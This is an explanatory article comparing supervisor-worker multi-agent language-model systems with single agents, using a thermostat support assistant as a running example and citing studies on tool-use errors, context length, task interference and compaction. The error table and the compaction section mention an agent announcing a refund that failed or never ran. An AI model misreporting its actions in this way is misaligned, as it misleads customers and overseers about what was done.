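# Supervisor and worker agents in language-model systems: when a central coordinator makes fewer errors than a single agent

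## What a supervisor and its workers are

A supervisor-worker system is a group of AI agents in which one agent, the supervisor, divides a task among the others, the workers, and combines their results. Each agent runs on a large language model, a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. Developers also call the supervisor an orchestrator, coordinator, manager or lead agent, and the workers subagents. They build these systems for web research, programming, office work and customer support. The usual alternative is a single agent that does the whole task.

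Advocates of the supervisor design expect it to invent fewer facts and misuse its tools less often than a single agent. The results so far are uneven. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and a matched number of steps. The supervisor design scored 80.8% higher than the single agent on financial analysis and 50.3% lower on a planning game.

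### The agent loop

Suppose a company sells smart thermostats and runs a support assistant for orders, billing and device faults. The assistant has 12 tools for each of these domains, 36 in all. A tool is an ordinary program the assistant can run, such as a search of the order database or a form that issues a refund. A customer writes that a replacement thermostat has not arrived, that the company charged for it twice, and that the old one keeps losing its wifi connection. Solving this case takes 12 tool calls, four per domain, which is typical for the company.

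A language model can only write text, so it cannot start a program itself. Instead, it writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and the values to run it with, for example `get_order` with the order number 48213. Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then rereads the text, including the result, and writes another tool call or a final answer. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in *How we built our multi-agent research system* as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model.

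Kim and colleagues write the loop as three equations. Let hₜ be the history at step t, meaning the task and everything that has happened since. The model, π, turns the history into an action: aₜ = π(hₜ). The environment, E, consists of the databases and programs behind the tools, and it returns an observation: oₜ = E(aₜ). The software then appends the action and observation to the history: hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ). The common form of this loop comes from *ReAct* (2022), which added free text to an agent's possible actions so that the model can write out its reasoning between tool calls.

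A model's context is all the text it reads before producing its next output. Engineers measure it in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and providers bill by the token. Every model has a context limit, and the software has to cut something when the history exceeds it. Anthropic's research agent saves its plan to separate storage at the start because the software truncates any context above 200,000 tokens.

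A single agent keeps the whole case in one context. When the support assistant makes its twelfth tool call, for example to run a remote diagnosis of the old thermostat, its context holds instructions for three domains, descriptions of 36 tools and the results of 11 earlier calls, eight of which concern parcels and invoices.

### Hallucinations and tool-use errors

A hallucination is a statement that a model presents as fact without support in its sources or in the tool results. For example, an assistant hallucinates if it promises delivery on Thursday when no tool returned a date. A tool-use error concerns the tool calls themselves. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, split a call into two steps, selecting a tool and filling in its arguments (the values it needs), and an agent can go wrong at either. It can also leave out a call or misreport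 what a call returned.

| Tool-use error | Example in the thermostat case |
|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent calls `cancel_order` when it needs the parcel's location |
| Nonexistent tool | The agent calls `track_parcel`, which nobody at the company ever built |
| Wrong arguments | The agent looks up an invoice with the order number |
| Missing call | The agent tells the customer that the warranty has expired without looking it up |
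| False report | The refund tool returns an error and the agent announces a refund |

Researchers use the word "hallucination" for different parts of this table. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, apply "tool hallucination" to the first three rows. Lin and colleagues also include claims to have finished a step that never ran. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, distinguishes "functional hallucination", a well-formed but wrong action, from a false statement. This distinction is useful because a few lines of code can reject a call to a tool that does not exist, whereas catching an invented delivery date requires comparing it with the evidence. The false report fits both categories because it is a false statement about a call.

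Tools also fail through no fault of the model. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how models recover from failed calls, puts unstable outside services in a separate category. A timeout in the order database is not the agent's error, but the agent makes one if it then tells the customer that the order does not exist.

Tool-use errors are still common in strong models. Qi and colleagues tested four recent ones, which picked a wrong or unavailable tool in 3.9% to 8.6% of requests when the tools had their original names. When the researchers replaced the right tool with an equivalent one that had a different name, the rate rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%. The likely cause is a habit from training. In a separate test of six models, Qi and colleagues removed the list of tools and gave each model every request ten times. On average, 61% to 78% of the answers to a request named the same tool, depending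 on the model. A company that renames `issue_refund` to `credit_customer` may therefore see errors that never appeared in its earlier tests.

In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026), the most frequent errors were wrong tool names or missing information, and redundant calls. Arguments of the wrong type and invented arguments were rarer. A redundant call only wastes tokens if it is a lookup, but it pays the customer twice if it issues a refund.

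### One cycle of the system

A supervisor runs the same loop as any other agent, except that its tools are other agents. In the documentation from LangChain, a company that makes a framework for building agents, the developer wraps each worker as a tool. The supervisor's tool list then has one entry for each worker, such as `schedule_event`, and none of the calendar's own commands. The thermostat company's supervisor has three such tools: an orders worker, a billing worker and a device worker. One cycle runs as follows.

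1. **Plan.** The supervisor reads the customer's message and splits it into the missing parcel, the double charge and the wifi fault.
2. **Assign.** It writes a brief for each worker, with the part of the task and the facts the worker needs, such as the customer number.
3. **Work.** Each worker runs its own loop in its own context and makes its four tool calls. The workers can run one after another or at the same time.
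4. **Report.** Each worker returns a short text. The supervisor does not see the tool results behind it unless the developer passes them on.
5. **Check.** The supervisor, or a further model, compares the reports with the briefs, with one another and, where it has access, with the tool results.
6. **Combine.** The supervisor writes one reply to the customer.
7. **Stop or repeat.** If something is missing, the supervisor writes new briefs before it answers. Otherwise it sends the reply.

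Steps 2 and 4 pass on limited information. By default, a LangChain worker receives only the supervisor's request, so it can't interpret a phrase such as "the same time tomorrow" if the request leaves out the necessary context from the earlier conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, a worker similarly starts by default with its own context, instructions and tools, and returns only a summary. One built-in worker searches code and has no tools for editing it.

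Designs differ most in steps 5 and 7. LangChain's tutorial system has no separate check by a model. The supervisor merges the reports, and the developer can add a pause for a person to approve an email before it is sent. Anthropic's research system can repeat the cycle, because its lead agent reads the workers' findings and either creates more workers or stops. A separate citation agent then finds the passages in the documents that support each claim.

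Here is how the two versions of the support assistant compare when the single agent and the workers make one tool call per output, and the supervisor calls all three workers in one output and needs one round without a separate check.

| | Single agent | Supervisor | Each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools to choose from | 36 | 3 (the workers) | 12 |
| Results in context before the final output | 12 tool results | 3 reports | 4 tool results |
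| Outputs the model writes | 13 | 2 | 5 |

### Routers, handoffs, pools and peers

A fixed router reads a message once, picks a department and passes the message on. It makes no plan that it could later revise. LangChain describes its router as stateless, meaning it keeps nothing from one message to the next and must route every follow-up again. The thermostat customer's message is hard for a router to handle because it concerns three departments. LangChain's router can query several sources at once and merge the answers, but a router of this kind does not respond to an incomplete answer by sending the billing agent back for another invoice.

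In a handoff, the worker takes over the conversation. OpenAI's guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes a triage agent that passes customers to a billing agent or a refund agent, which then writes the replies. In the supervisor design, which OpenAI calls "agents as tools", a manager calls the specialists and writes the reply itself. With handoffs, the thermostat customer would speak to up to three agents in turn. Each specialist can ask the customer questions directly, which a worker behind a supervisor cannot do. LangChain recommends handoffs when specialists need to do this, and a single agent when there are only a few tools. OpenAI also advises starting with one agent, because splitting too early adds prompts, logs and approval steps without necessarily improving the work.

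Independent agents work on the task without any contact with each other, and a last step pools their answers. Kim and colleagues deliberately kept this step as simple as possible, joining the outputs without comparing them. Other systems take a majority vote. Pooling suits questions with one right answer, but it works badly with tools that change something, since three agents that each handle the double charge could issue three refunds.

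Agents can also communicate directly. In what Kim and colleagues call a decentralized system, every agent exchanges messages with every other over several rounds until they reach a consensus. The billing agent could check with the orders agent whether the company had shipped two thermostats. Connecting ten agents this way takes 45 links, while connecting a supervisor to ten workers takes ten. Kim and colleagues also tested a hybrid, in which a supervisor's workers have some direct links to each other.

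Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a simpler, related arrangement in which one model drafts a support email and another checks it against the company's knowledge base and returns it with corrections. The second model checks the work as a supervisor would, but no model divides the task among workers.

### Origins

Two 2023 papers each developed part of the supervisor design. *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to split a request into tasks, choose a specialist model for each from the online library Hugging Face, run the models and write an answer from their results. The helpers were image, speech and text models that each did one job without a loop of their own. In *BOLAA*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used agents as workers, one to write search queries and one to click buttons in a simulated online shop, but left a controller based on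 a language model to future work. On 900 shopping tasks, their arrangement had the highest average score with 11 of the 15 models they tried, and a single agent did better with the other four. Later frameworks combined a language-model supervisor with agents as workers. In December 2024 Anthropic published a list of standard patterns which, as the programmer Simon Willison summarized it, separated "orchestrator-workers" from routing. In March 2025 OpenAI replaced an experimental library called Swarm with its Agents SDK, and Willison, in *OpenAI Agents SDK*, singled out the handoff as its interesting idea. OpenAI now also offers a service that coordinates several agents for developers. For teams that have decided they need more than one agent, Anthropic's 2026 guide recommends a supervisor with workers as the first pattern to try for most uses.

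### Expected gains and costs

The argument that a supervisor and its workers make fewer errors than a single agent rests on three claims. The first is that a model makes fewer errors when its context holds less irrelevant material. The device worker never reads an invoice, so it avoids any mistakes that switching between subjects might cause. The second is that a model chooses better among 12 tools than among 36. However, software can also shorten a single agent's list by retrieving only the tools that look relevant before each choice. The supervisor must also choose a worker, and if it sends the double charge to the orders worker, that worker will have no tool to fix it. The third claim is that a second model catches mistakes before they reach the customer. Kim and colleagues found that errors spread less under a supervisor than among independent agents whose work nobody checks, but this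 doesn't show how a supervisor compares with a single agent.

Dividing work among agents also has drawbacks, which need measuring too. Information gets lost between agents. Suppose the orders worker discovers that the company shipped two thermostats but leaves this out of its report because its brief covered only a missing parcel. The billing worker then sees two charges for the same product and refunds one as a mistake. A single agent would have had both facts in one context. Workers can also pass on invented facts as reliable ones, which Lin and colleagues call communication hallucinations.

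A supervisor design can be faster or slower than a single agent. In the table above, the supervisor design takes 17 model outputs and the single agent takes 13. If the three workers run at the same time, the customer waits for only seven outputs in a row (the plan, five steps by the workers and the reply), but the supervisor must wait for its slowest worker. If the supervisor calls the workers one after another, it writes four outputs (three briefs and the reply), and the customer waits for 19 in a row.

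Token use is harder to estimate from the number of outputs, because each worker has a shorter context than a single agent but needs its own instructions. Anthropic reports that its agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. These figures suggest that a supervisor system uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent, although they come from general use and do not compare the two designs on the same tasks.

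## Finding out whether one agent fails because it switches between tasks

A single agent that handles the whole thermostat case in one context could go wrong in several ways. When it reaches the wifi fault, it may copy an order number from the parcel search into a field that needs the device's serial number. It may keep the clipped style it used for the invoice when the customer needs patient instructions. If it assumed at the start that the company shipped one thermostat, it may keep assuming this after a result shows two. If the software has shortened a long conversation, it may have dropped the customer's remark about having already restarted the router, and the agent may invent what the customer has tried.

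A supervisor can help only if the company's model makes errors when it switches between tasks. Many of the experiments used models that are now old, so the newer results matter most.

### Irrelevant results and long contexts

When a model writes a token, it gives a weight to every earlier token in its context and draws most on those with the highest weights, a process called attention. Irrelevant text takes some of the weight, especially when it resembles the text the model needs, and a support case is full of order, invoice and serial numbers that look alike. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes a support agent that must diagnose a fault while its context still holds over 2,000 tokens of order history. Its remedy is a separate lookup agent that reads the history and passes on 50 to 100 tokens. The guide does not measure how much this helps.

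In many tests, models do worse simply because the input is longer. In *Context Rot* (2025), the database company Chroma tested 18 models and found that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. According to *Slipstream* (2026), accuracy falls even when all the relevant information is still in the context, and published estimates of the loss range from 13.9% to 85%. The 12 results in the thermostat case, at 2,000 tokens each, come to about 24,000 tokens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a test in which 11 of 13 models scored less than half their short-context result at 32,000 tokens, so the models of a few years ago could have done worse on a case of this size.

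Newer models cope with much longer contexts. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming and research tasks and varied how long the record could grow before the software replaced it with a summary. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether this happened at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. If old material seriously disturbed these models, keeping more of it should have lowered their scores. GPT-5.3-Codex's score for reproducing research papers rose from 0.38 at 160,000 tokens to about 0.60 at 260,000 and above. In these runs, however, nearly everything in the context belonged to one project, whereas an agent that switches between tasks carries unrelated material, such as an invoice when it is diagnosing a wifi problem.

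Models still struggle with long web searches. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four strong open models on searches of up to 100 turns. On the hardest question set, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended with it giving up or offering a wrong answer that it said it was unsure of, usually long before the context was full. These endings became more common as failed attempts accumulated in the record. Telling the model to keep searching lowered the rate only to 57.8%. For the thermostat assistant, this suggests that five failed attempts to reach the device may harm the rest of the case more than a successful parcel lookup of the same length.

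### The clinical workload study

The most direct comparison of one agent with a supervisor on mixed work is *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads* (Klang, Omar and colleagues, 2026), from a hospital group in New York. The researchers gave four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano, Llama-2-70B and Qwen-3-8B) batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 small tasks of three kinds: finding an abstract among 234,650 cancer-research records, extracting fields from a discharge note, and calculating a drug dose. Each task had one correct answer, and only an exact match counted. The single agent received the whole batch, all the tools and up to ten turns per task. In the other design, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool, then merged the answers. Each model ran ten batches of every size in both designs.

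| | Single agent, 5 tasks | Single agent, 80 tasks | Orchestrator and workers, 5 tasks | Orchestrator and workers, 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all four models | 73.1% | 16.6% | 90.6% | 65.3% |
| Tokens per batch, GPT-4.1-mini | 25,000 | 3.9 million | 3,700 | 60,000 |

GPT-4.1-mini, the best of the four models, scored 96% as a single agent on five tasks and 33.9% on eighty. With workers, it scored between 91.4% and 96% at every batch size. At the largest size, the single agent used 65 times as many tokens, mainly because it processed a growing record again at every turn. The single agent finished the five-task batches in about a third of the time the orchestrator needed, but at eighty tasks the orchestrator took roughly a third of the single agent's time.

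These results are strong evidence for separate contexts when dozens of unrelated tasks arrive together. They are weaker evidence about the thermostat case, which has three parts and 12 tool calls. The gap between the designs became statistically clear only above ten tasks, and at five tasks GPT-4.1-mini did equally well with either design. Many of the large single-agent runs with Llama and Qwen also stopped without returning a usable answer. If the scoring counted those runs as wrong, crashes caused part of the collapse.

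The workers' accuracy also fell, from 90.6% to 65.3%, although each worker saw only one task regardless of batch size. The likely cause is the orchestrator, which still had to handle the whole list and merge up to eighty answers. Klang and colleagues also did not run batches of one kind of task. An eighty-task batch is both longer and more mixed than a five-task batch, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a long context from the effect of switching between tasks.

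### Habits that carry over from the previous task

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, measured how switching tasks changes a model's accuracy. They gave a model six turns of one task with correct answers filled in, then one request for a different task, and compared its accuracy with that on the same request without any history. The tasks included summarizing news, judging film reviews and answering multiple-choice questions in abstract algebra. After six news summaries, accuracy on algebra fell by 7.6% for GPT-4, 10.4% for GPT-3.5, 19.3% for Llama-2-7B and 22.6% for Mistral-7B, though the uncertainty for GPT-3.5 was larger than the drop. After six film reviews, accuracy on algebra fell by 9.2% for GPT-4 but rose by 12.2% for Mistral-7B. When the order was reversed, with a film review last, most of the changes were below 3%.

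The direction and size of the effect were hard to predict. Gupta and colleagues looked for a link with the length of the earlier answers and found none, and a measure of how different the two tasks were correlated only weakly with the loss. They also proposed a sensitivity score that needs no correct answers. If r* is the model's answer to a request u without history, and h is the history, then

τ = average of log [P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h)].

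A positive τ means that the conversation history made the model less confident in the answer it would otherwise have given. A company could compute τ from real conversations if its provider discloses the model's probabilities, which OpenAI did not do for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But τ is only a rough guide to changes in accuracy. Llama-2 had a τ of 31.51 when algebra followed algebra, yet its accuracy fell by only 1.4%.

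Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Continuity*, tested whether models notice a change of subject. They joined unrelated conversations and asked ten models, at each user message, whether the topic had changed and which earlier messages still mattered. No earlier message matters once the topic has changed. In conversations made of factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B wrongly marked earlier messages as relevant at 88% of the changes and GPT-4o-mini at 45%, while o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at fewer than 1%. Casual conversations were harder, and o3 made this mistake at 31% of the changes, or 18% when a phrase announced the new subject. Most models also detected changes less reliably late in a conversation. Stronger models therefore seem to have much less of this weakness when the subjects are clearly distinct. The change is less obvious when a customer moves from asking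 about a charge for a thermostat to reporting a fault in it.

### Early assumptions that stay in the record

Customers often explain a problem bit by bit. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, cut 600 complete instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal them one message at a time. The instructions covered six kinds of work, including writing code, querying databases and calling tools. Fifteen models ran every instruction ten times in each setting, for more than 200,000 conversations. Average performance was 90% when the model got the whole instruction at once and 65% when it got one piece at a time. Models that received all the pieces in one message did nearly as well as with the original text, so the cutting itself did not cause the drop.

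The models tended to answer too early, assume the missing details, and then build on their own wrong answers. Their best runs got only somewhat worse, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction more than doubled. Splitting an instruction over two messages was enough to cause the problem. Reasoning models such as o3 got worse by about as much as the others.

In a further experiment on four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59.1% when the instruction came in pieces and 76.6% when the user then repeated everything in one last message. It scored 90.9% when the same pieces came as one list in an empty context. A worker that starts with a complete brief has the same advantage as in this last case. However, a supervisor that has misunderstood the customer will write its mistake into the brief, and a single agent can get the same benefit if the software restarts it with a clean list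 of the customer's facts.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Scores fell by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 19.3 for GPT-4o, so Luna still lost about 70% as much as GPT-4o. To find out whether the models' own earlier replies caused the loss, they replaced all of those replies with the word "Acknowledged" and asked for the final answer again. The average score across all tasks rose by only 2.7 points, but it rose by 22.3 on tool calls and fell by 13.3 on code, presumably because earlier drafts of a program are useful. Replacements as long as the original replies had the same effect as the one-word ones, so the content of the replies mattered more than their length. The large gain on tool calls suggests that a support agent's own earlier guesses can do more harm than the database results around them.

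The effect also persisted in two other tests. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions and follow-ups, GPT-5's score dropped from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 afterwards, although some of the follow-ups may have been harder. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) covers assistants that search documents before answering. Searching improved the answers but did not remove the loss, and splitting a question across messages also changed what the search found. For example, when the thermostat customer writes "it's doing it again", the search has little to match against the knowledge base.

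### What a shortened record leaves out

When a context nears its limit, the software usually has a model summarize it, deletes the old record and lets the agent continue from the summary. Developers call this compaction. A 24,000-token thermostat case would not normally trigger it, but a week-long exchange with logs and photographs might.

Summaries tend to keep the goal and omit the restrictions. One of the programming tasks that Salle and colleagues used had three rules against cheating, such as a ban on internet access. On average, about one rule was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. In real programming sessions, summaries omitted instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. Salle and colleagues also cite an earlier test in which only about 17% of users' restrictions, such as "do not delete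 any emails until I confirm", survived. A support agent could likewise lose a customer's request not to cancel the old order.

A summary can also add things. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) examines 29 prompts that agent systems use for compaction. Most of them ask for decisions and next steps. Much of the reasoning in the resulting summaries had no source in any tool result, and the agent could not distinguish it from established fact. Most failed runs followed a particular unsourced entry. If the summary of the thermostat case lists "refund the second charge" as a plan, the agent may later report the refund as done. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), a summary can also change how settled a matter appears, and an agent that does not know what the software removed has little reason to look for it.

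### A test for the thermostat assistant

These results don't show how the company's own model will behave on its cases, but the company can measure that with a few hundred old cases that have three parts and known correct outcomes. The model, the instructions and the list of 36 tools should stay the same throughout, because a shorter tool list would help for reasons unrelated to task switching.

1. Run each part alone. The agent starts with an empty record and receives two customer messages about one part, for example the double charge. Score the tool calls and every factual statement in the reply.
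2. Run the three parts in sequence in one context: two messages about the parcel, two about the charge, two about the wifi. Rotate the order so that each part comes first, second and third equally often.
3. Interleave them. The same six messages now arrive as parcel, charge, wifi, parcel, charge, wifi.

The messages need to be split the same way in all three runs because Laban and colleagues found that spreading information over several messages lowers scores by itself. Suppose the agent gets 95% of the parts right when it handles each one alone, 93% when it handles them in sequence, and 86% when they are interleaved. Having the other parts in the context then lowers accuracy by two percentage points, and switching between them lowers it by seven more. The simplest fix is to have the software keep the agent on one part until it is finished, which doesn't require a second agent.

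Comparing an agent's success rate on whole cases with its success rate on single parts is misleading. If a case has three parts that each succeed 95% of the time alone, and the failures are independent, all three succeed in only 86% of cases, even without any switching. A single agent that completes 86% of its cases therefore shows no loss from switching.

The two-point loss could come from the length of the history or from the change of subject. To find out which, the company can add a run in which the wifi fault follows other, finished wifi cases of the same total length. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026) uses this kind of same-task history as its baseline, whereas Gupta and colleagues used an empty history. But earlier cases also serve as worked examples and can raise the score. For Mistral-7B, six earlier algebra questions raised accuracy on the next one by 32.9%. Comparing a mixed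 history with a same-task one may therefore overstate the harm from switching.

With 200 cases, which make 600 parts, random variation alone can produce a difference of two or three points, so the seven-point loss in the example would be convincing but the two-point loss would not. Repeated runs help because the same input can lead to different outcomes. When Li and colleagues reran some of their edited conversations at the setting meant to make outputs as repeatable as possible, only 72% had the same kind of outcome all three times.

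Sometimes the agent does worse on a part alone than in sequence, as it would on the billing part if the company had shipped two thermostats. In that case the parts depend on each other, and separate workers would need the missing facts in their briefs.

The company should also read the failed cases. An invoice number in an order lookup suggests that the agent confused competing results, and a wrong format suggests that it carried over a habit from the previous part. If the company suspects that an early assumption caused the error, it can use Li and colleagues' method of replaying the failed case with the agent's earlier replies neutralized and the tool results unchanged, to see whether the error disappears.

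The performance a single agent loses by switching between tasks is roughly the most that separate contexts could recover, before subtracting the losses from handing work over. Anchan and Sen express this as a formula. Let ε(c) be the chance that a step fails when the context holds c tokens, and let g(c) = −log(1 − ε(c)). The sum of g over all steps is the negative logarithm of the chance that every step succeeds. For a single agent, c grows with every step. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but each handover adds a loss h.

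Anchan and Sen illustrate this with invented but plausible values: a 1,000-token task, 400 new tokens per step, 300-token summaries, g(c) = 0.002 + 0.000005c, and h = 0.02. With these values, a single agent has a 79% chance of completing 12 steps without error, while three agents working in sequence, with four steps each, have an 82% chance. The advantage disappears if each handover loses about 4% instead of 2%. A supervisor can easily incur losses that large because each worker requires both a brief and a report.

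They then tested the model with real runs of a bookkeeping task. To measure the handover loss, they compared agents that kept their full record to fresh agents that took over from a summary. From this loss and the single agent's error rates, they predicted that dividing the work into five-step pieces would help from about 10 steps onwards. It helped at 20, 50 and 100 steps, and each success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction. They ran nothing shorter than 20 steps, so the prediction is untested around 12 steps, where the thermostat case lies. It is also based on a single model and task.

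### Managing one agent's context instead

A single agent, however, does not have to keep everything in its context, because the software can delete old tool results, summarize the record (compaction), or store it in files that the agent can reopen. Anthropic writes that compaction is easing the limits of single agents, and that some teams spent months on multi-agent systems before finding that better prompting of one agent worked equally well.

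Xia and colleagues compared these options directly on three sets of search questions. Their supervisor could hand a subtask to a sub-agent and get back only a summary.

| Average accuracy | Qwen3.5 | GLM-4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, full record | 54.4% | 51.8% |
| One agent, old results deleted and the rest summarized when long | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Agent with sub-agents | 64.9% | 57.5% |

A single agent could achieve most of the gain, and for the weaker model the single agent was better. The gains also required more tool calls. On the hardest questions, Qwen made 22 calls with its full record, 47 with deletion and summaries, and 57 with sub-agents. On the question set where the models gave up least often, running the plain agent several times and voting among its confident answers matched or beat the other methods for the same number of calls.

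The support assistant's software should delete old tool results first and keep the customer's messages in full. Salle and colleagues argue that shortening the context does little harm in current benchmarks because the agent's progress is saved on disk, where it can read it again. The agent can also look up a deleted order record again, but the customer's own words and the promises the agent has made may exist only in the context. Company rules belong in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the software puts at the start of every context. The rules that disappeared in Salle and colleagues' experiment were in the first user message, which the summary replaced.

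Storing the full record in a file is a limited safeguard. When Salle and colleagues did this, no model improved, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026) describes a more active arrangement, in which the agent can archive or restore the exact text of each block of its record. It sees a label for each block, so it at least knows that there is something to fetch.

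Compaction loses whatever the summary leaves out, just as a supervisor misses whatever a worker leaves out of its report. The instruction in *RECAP* (2026) is to write "a handoff summary for another agent", although the same model will read it and continue the task. Dropping old tool results instead avoids this loss as long as the agent can fetch them again.

The company should therefore add a fourth run to its test, in which one agent handles the three parts in sequence and, after each part, the software replaces that part's tool results with a short note, such as "two thermostats shipped on order 48213". If the agent then scores as well as it does when each part is run alone, using a supervisor to separate the contexts would bring no further gain, and a supervisor would have to be justified by the shorter tool lists, the checking or the speed. If a gap remains and is larger than the loss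 from handing the work over, separate workers are worth building.

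## Dividing the tools among workers

A company that has stopped one part of a case from interfering with the next may still want workers because each has a shorter tool list. If the thermostat company splits its 36 tools by domain, each worker chooses among 12. This reduces errors only if the full list causes more mistakes than the supervisor makes when it picks a worker. Even then, the split is worth building only if there is no simpler way to shorten the list.

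### Why long tool lists cause errors

Each tool has a description that gives the model its name, its purpose and the arguments it accepts. The software normally puts every description into the context before the customer's first message. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives an example in which the descriptions of 58 tools from five outside services take about 55,000 tokens. Other tools have much shorter descriptions, and Anthropic's guide for agent developers gives an estimate of 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for 50 tools. At these rates, the descriptions of the company's 36 tools would take between 7,000 and 34,000 tokens, compared with about 24,000 for all 12 results in the thermostat case.

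The length of the descriptions is probably not the main problem. Li (2026), in *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail*, tested how well a model chooses from a list of skills. A skill is a named set of instructions for one kind of job, and an agent picks one much as it picks a tool. Li added about 30, 100 or 300 tokens of instructions to each entry, and accuracy hardly changed, even though the longest version added about 40,000 tokens to a list of 150 skills. However, the instructions came from templates, which may be easier for a model to ignore than real documentation.

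Models make more mistakes when tools are similar. Anthropic lists choosing the wrong tool and passing the wrong arguments as the most common failures, especially when tools have names as close as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. In Li's tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always chose correctly from 20 clearly different skills. With ten skills and a lookalike for each, such as an average and a sum, accuracy fell by 18 to 30 points. With two lookalikes for each of the ten, GPT-4o chose correctly 70% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 37%.

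Dividing tools among workers reduces confusion between similar tools only if they go to different workers. If the company has `get_order_status`, `get_refund_status` and `get_device_status`, a split by domain gives each to a different worker. But `cancel_order` and `cancel_shipment` both go to the orders worker, which can still confuse them. The remedy is to merge the two tools or explain the difference in their descriptions.

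Each domain also brings its own rules. LangChain's *Benchmarking Single Agent Performance* (2025) measured the combined effect of extra tools and extra rules on the company's email assistant. LangChain ran 30 scheduling tasks and 30 customer-support tasks three times each while adding unrelated domains such as human resources. With seven domains, GPT-4o passed 2% of the scheduling runs. The reasoning model o1 passed 71% with the scheduling domain alone and stayed about level as LangChain added domains. Accuracy on support tasks that needed at least three tool calls fell faster at first than accuracy on shorter ones.

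The scheduling tasks needed only two calendar tools and one for sending email, so choosing the wrong tool was probably not the main cause of failure. As the number of domains grew, the assistant more often forgot particular rules, such as one about customers in the European Union. A worker that reads only the billing rules avoids this problem, but shortening a single agent's tool list without shortening its instructions does not.

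Even one unneeded tool can hurt a model's performance. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) tested six models on questions they could answer without any tool, and the share they answered fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when a related but unnecessary tool became available. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the share fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials. Dividing the tools among workers does not solve this problem, because workers have tools too. One sentence of instructions about the tool's scope raised the share by up to 45.6 percentage points, but it also led to models skipping some calls they should have made.

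### How accuracy falls as the list grows

Dividing a handful of skills among several agents brings little benefit. Li took three systems with three or four agents each and rewrote each system's agents as skills of a single agent, which did the whole task in one output. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy went from 94% to 92% on school mathematics and from 84% to 88% on questions that combine facts from several passages. Token use fell by 54% on average and running time by half. Both versions scored 100% on programming, but that test only checked whether the code had valid syntax.

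Li then let the library grow from 5 to 200 skills drawn from eight domains. Both GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini stayed above 90% up to 20 skills, declined steadily beyond 30 and reached about 20% at 200. A simple curve fits the results well:

accuracy ≈ α / (1 + (n/κ)^γ)

Here n is the number of skills, α is the accuracy with a short list, κ is the list length at which accuracy has halved, and γ sets how steeply it falls. The fitted κ and γ were 91.8 and 1.72 for GPT-4o-mini, and 83.5 and 1.56 for GPT-4o. These values give an accuracy of roughly 76% to 81% for a list of 36 skills and about 93% or 94% for a list of 12. Accuracy declines gradually on these curves, with no safe length after which it suddenly drops, although Li calls the decline a phase transition. The larger libraries also contained more skills that resembled each other, so the curve combines the effects of length and similarity.

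Letting the model choose in two stages recovered much of the loss. Li built libraries of up to 120 skills in groups of three near-synonyms and had the model pick a group, then a skill within it. With 60 or more skills, accuracy rose from about 45% to between 83% and 85% for GPT-4o-mini, and from about 63% to 72% for GPT-4o. Some of the errors would not matter in practice, because the test accepted only one skill from each group. If it expected "Calculate Sum", for example, it marked "Compute Total" as wrong. The experiment also involved no workers, since one model made both choices, as a single agent can.

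Newer models seem to handle long tool lists better than these older ones. *ComplexMCP* (2026) added irrelevant tools to the lists of four models, including Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and several of them still completed fewer tasks. *TRACER* (2026) compared a full list of 128 tools with a short list of five that software selected for each step. GPT-5.4 chose the right tool 4.7 points more often from the short list, and Grok-4 did about equally well with both. On a separate banking test, both models did better with the full list. A long list therefore seems to lower current models' accuracy per choice by a few points, compared with tens of points for Li's older models.

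### One agent, a swarm and a supervisor

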